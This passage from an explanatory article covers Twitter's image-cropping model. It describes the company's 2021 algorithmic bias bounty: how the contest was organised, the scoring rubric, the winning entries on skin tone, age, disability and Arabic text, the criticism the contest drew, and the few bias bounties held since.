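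Twitter also stopped cropping image previews on its website on 10 November 2021. Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* noted that Twitter still cropped photos in tweets embedded on other websites and cut the preview images of linked articles to 16:9. Engadget and many other news sites avoided the 16:9 crop by attaching the main photo to the tweet separately. PetaPixel's *Twitter Finally Enables Full-Size Photos on the Web* (2021) added that some photos could still appear slightly cropped.

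None of these reports establishes whether the crop model or a simpler rule chose the remaining crops. Twitter does not appear to have announced that it had retired the model completely, so it may not have switched the model off in November 2021, when it stopped cropping most photos.

X still shows most single photos whole in 2026. Photos as tall as 3:4 appear without reduction, and X fits taller ones into a 3:4 frame (*Got the right Twitter image size?*). The display of multiple photos has changed more. For years Twitter arranged them in a grid of small thumbnails, but during 2026 X began to replace the grid with a row that viewers swipe sideways. The row shows the first image at full size with the edge of the next beside it (Altug, 2026, *Twitter Carousel*). By late November, all users could put up to 20 images or videos in one of these rows (Hutchinson, 2026, *X expands access to video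 creation features*).

Arcieri's picture of McConnell and Obama would still be too tall to show in full. It is about 600 pixels wide, so a 3:4 frame would show about 800 pixels of its height, a little over a quarter of the image. If X still crops such photos to the centre, the preview would probably show only the white space between the two men.

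## The August 2021 bias bounty and the contests that followed it

In July 2021, while the crop model was still choosing some image previews, Twitter offered prizes to anyone who could show that the model caused harms that the company's own study had missed. Twitter called the contest the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. The idea came from computer security, where companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws in their software.

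### From bug bounties to bias bounties

In a security bug bounty, a company tells outsiders which of its products they may test and what it will pay for. Someone who finds a flaw, such as a way to take over another person's account, reports it to the company, whose staff check the report, fix the flaw and pay according to how serious it is. Platforms such as HackerOne run these programmes for many companies. Google alone paid $3 million in security bounties in 2016, at rates from $100 to $31,337 per flaw, according to *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* (Rubinovitz, 2018).

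JB Rubinovitz proposed paying for reports of bias in the same way. Companies kept releasing biased AI systems, and usually faced nothing worse than bad press when someone noticed. The people affected rarely got enough coverage to win an apology or a fix, and nobody paid them for documenting the problem. Large companies that already ran security bounties could extend them to cover bias. Governments could also require bias bounties, most easily for software they used themselves.

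Rubinovitz expected a large number of false reports and expected companies to resist hiring people to check them. Under the proposal, each company would also define bias by its own values, so it could exclude the complaints it found most unwelcome.

The protests of September 2020 were much like what Rubinovitz had described. Users tested the crop without pay, and Twitter learned from the results. Rumman Chowdhury, who became director of the META team after the complaints, told Tech Brew that companies in this position are "essentially getting free labor".

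### Four weeks to organise a contest

Chowdhury had thought of a bias contest about three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. In June 2021, she received an email inviting ideas for the AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists that meets at the conference. That left about four weeks to plan the contest. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, recruited Kyra Yee, the lead author of Twitter's study, and Irene Font Peradejordi, a user researcher who had joined a few weeks before.

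Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, approved the plan, and Williams took it through the legal, security, marketing and budget departments. The contract had to let people from any country take part, and the publicity had to distinguish the contest from Twitter's security bounty. Trade secrets were less of a worry, because Twitter had already published the code with its study. Yee thought the study was too narrow, partly because it had reduced race to Black and white, and wanted outsiders to look for problems the team had not considered.

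Twitter gave entrants the saliency model and the code that cropped images around the model's highest-scoring point (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered, supply code and data that reproduced it, and suggest a score for their own work. They also had to add something substantial to what Yee and colleagues had found.

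Eight entries had arrived when Williams went to bed on the last evening. By morning there were four times as many, and the team had less than 48 hours to grade them. It then passed them to four judges:

- Ariel Herbert-Voss, a research scientist at OpenAI and co-founder of the AI Village
- Matt Mitchell, a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation and founder of the non-profit CryptoHarlem
- Patrick Hall, principal scientist at Bnh.ai, a law firm specialising in AI
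- Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, a veteran hacker who was then Twitter's head of security

The prizes came to $7,000: $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries. Some users thought this was far too little. The Verge pointed out in *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases in its automatic image crops* that Twitter's security programme would pay $7,700 for a single flaw that let an attacker take over an account.

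### How to score a harm

Yee told Tech Brew that a security report is fairly easy to judge because an attacker either can get into a system or cannot. But people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair, so two judges can accept the same evidence and rate a harm differently. In Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, Chowdhury called the rubric the hardest part of the project. Researchers had written a good deal about types of harm, but she found very little that listed them separately and gave each a value.

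The team wrote its own rubric and asked the judges and Twitter's legal and risk staff to comment on it. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rubric's parts.

| Part of the score | What earned more points |
|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Ordinary photos, rather than images that someone had doctored to manipulate the crop |
| Type of harm | Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation, rather than reputational, psychological or economic harm |
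| Damage | More severe harm, and harm measured across several aspects of identity |
| Affected users | A larger number of people |
| Likelihood (ordinary photos only) | Harm that was more likely to occur |
| Exploitability (doctored images only) | An attack that took little effort or skill |
| Justification | A strong case that the harm mattered, with a well-motivated method |
| Clarity | A conclusive demonstration |
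| Creativity | A more creative approach |

The first two rows set the starting points, and the other criteria multiplied them, so a low mark on any one of those criteria reduced the whole score.

The ranking of harms suited a tool that determines who appears in a photo. A contest about lending or hiring software would need to give economic harm much more weight, so other companies could not copy the rubric unchanged.

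The scoring system's creators were not fully satisfied with it either. Members of the META team argued for entries that were not going to win, and at the last minute they added honourable mentions for work that seemed important but had scored too low to win.

### The winning entries

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize by altering artificial faces. He generated 16 realistic portraits with the neural network StyleGAN2-ADA and adjusted them to raise their saliency (Halladay, 2022, *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*). He then recorded which traits had changed.

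ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* gives his figures. Saliency rose in 37% of cases when the skin became lighter, or warmer and higher in contrast. It rose in 25% when the face became more stereotypically feminine, in 18% when it became younger, and in 18% when it became slimmer. If these are shares of the 16 portraits, they represent about six, four, three and three faces.

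The audits had compared photos of different people, which could differ in other ways. Kulynych compared each face with an altered version of itself, so he could rule out many of those differences. But he often changed several traits at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Some labels were also subjective. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* quotes his note that faces looked more feminine "as perceived by the coder". A higher score for a face alone does not show how often that person would appear in a real preview, because the model's score for a face depended on the rest of the picture.

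Second prize went to HALT AI, a Canadian start-up that examined pictures of several people. It found that the model almost never gave its highest score to someone with white hair, as ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* reported. The model was also more likely to cut out people in wheelchairs than people standing. The Register's *Twitter's AI image-crop algo is biased* (2021) describes this as a spatial bias against people lower in the picture. If so, the wheelchair itself may have had no effect on the model's choice, because a crop placed around a standing person's face can easily miss someone sitting beside them.

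Roya Pakzad, founder of the technology and human rights organisation Taraaz, came third. She translated the text of memes from English into Arabic and ran them through the model, which favoured the English text. The audits had covered only pictures of people. A meme often makes no sense without its words, so a crop that drops the Arabic text can hide the point of the post.

The prize for innovation went to the software engineer Vincenzo di Cicco, who found that the model favored emoji with lighter skin. Emoji allow a cleaner comparison than portraits because the same drawing comes in several skin tones, with no change in expression or lighting. However, a preference among small drawings may not hold for photographs.

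An anonymous entrant won the prize for the most generalizable work, meaning work that would apply to most types of algorithm. ZDNet describes the method as adding padding around an image to avoid the crop, while Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* mentions almost invisible pixels that could steer the model. These may be two accounts of one technique. Someone could use either method to influence which part of a picture other people saw, but also harmlessly, to keep a photo whole.

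Entries that won no prize covered other groups, including veterans. One entry found that the model tended to crop out people wearing turbans, yarmulkes and hijabs (Vanian, 2021, *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties to fix their A.I.*).

### Criticism of the contest

Kulynych said that a week was too short for rigorous work. In The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he warned that his entry had "plenty of limitations", but he still preferred quick reports to slow ones. Security researchers do not wait years for full proof before reporting a flaw, and he thought a bias bounty could likewise expose harmful software early, though with some false alarms.

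This works only if someone checks the reports afterwards. Twitter had little reason to check them because it was already retiring the model, and it told ZDNet that the goal "was not to identify additional changes" to its product. The entries are best read as leads of varying strength.

The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew that the worst harms often fall on small groups. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the rule would discourage researchers from studying bias against trans people. Costanza-Chock praised the points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community and the extra credit for measuring harm across several aspects of identity. The extra credit countered the emphasis on large numbers, but an entry about one small group would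 have gained nothing from it.

In a later report, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise, the League also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores. Without them, other organisers could not see how the rubric had worked in practice. The League added that the contest had neither credited nor rewarded the users who first raised the problem.

Other critics thought Twitter had risked very little. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but called the crop a "relatively unimportant algorithm", and noted that the systems that ordered the timeline and targeted advertisements remained closed. About 25 entrants were not paid for their work. He argued that companies pay more for reports of security flaws than for reports of bias because they have clear financial and legal reasons to fix security flaws, whereas the people harmed by biased algorithms are often not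 paying customers and regulators rarely intervene.

The researcher Paola Lopez argued in 2023 that even the access to the crop model was limited. Entrants could feed in pictures and get back saliency maps, scores and crops, but they could not see why the model scored a face as it did. In her view, the contest let Twitter claim to be transparent while collecting free work. The entries showed that this access was enough to expose unequal results, but explaining them would have required more access.

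Kulynych's broader objection was to the word "bias", because it suggests that a system is fine once it treats everyone equally, although some systems do harm by design. An algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people reading is doing what the company wants, so the company has no error to fix. Facial recognition that worked equally well on every face could still threaten everyone's privacy. He told ZDNet that companies might use bias bounties to make such systems look legitimate.

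Twitter had partly anticipated this by asking for "harms", a broader category than bias. The company had begun removing the crop months before the contest, so the episode does not show that a bounty can persuade a company to give up a product it wants to keep.

Two of the organisers, Yee and Font Peradejordi, later helped to write *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a more fundamental criticism based on a workshop about harms to queer people. It argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it runs a bounty on its own system, and that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. Kucenko and colleagues note, however, that companies may see even shared design as a burden.

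### Bias bounties since 2021

Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme. In September, Twitter's *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* (2021) concluded that the company could not solve such problems alone, but Twitter never held another public bias bounty. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed nearly all of the META team that November.

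The Algorithmic Justice League published its study of bounties for algorithmic harms in January 2022. The group warned that companies also need staff who can assess and act on the reports, and called for more protection for independent researchers.

Former organisers of Twitter's contest founded the non-profit Bias Buccaneers, which in 2022 offered $16,000 for models that labelled the skin tone, apparent gender and age of artificial faces. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results from that contest and no second one. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Chowdhury, announced ten contests in 2024. The first three concerned harmful chatbot answers, extremist images and sites for planting trees. The US Department of Defense also offered $24,000 that year for finding bias in a language model. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and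 tended to treat senior officers as male by default.

When Kucenko and colleagues searched in late 2024, Twitter was still the only company known to have held a bias bounty for its own AI. The research firm Forrester had predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, Halladay reported.

AI companies' bounty programmes now concentrate on security and misuse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's programme on HackerOne and OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, a similar platform, as covering vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting harmful content. Google's programme accepts reports of three of four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone manipulates a model through its input. It sends complaints about content elsewhere. Someone who found a chatbot stereotyping a group could report it to these companies but would probably not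 be paid.
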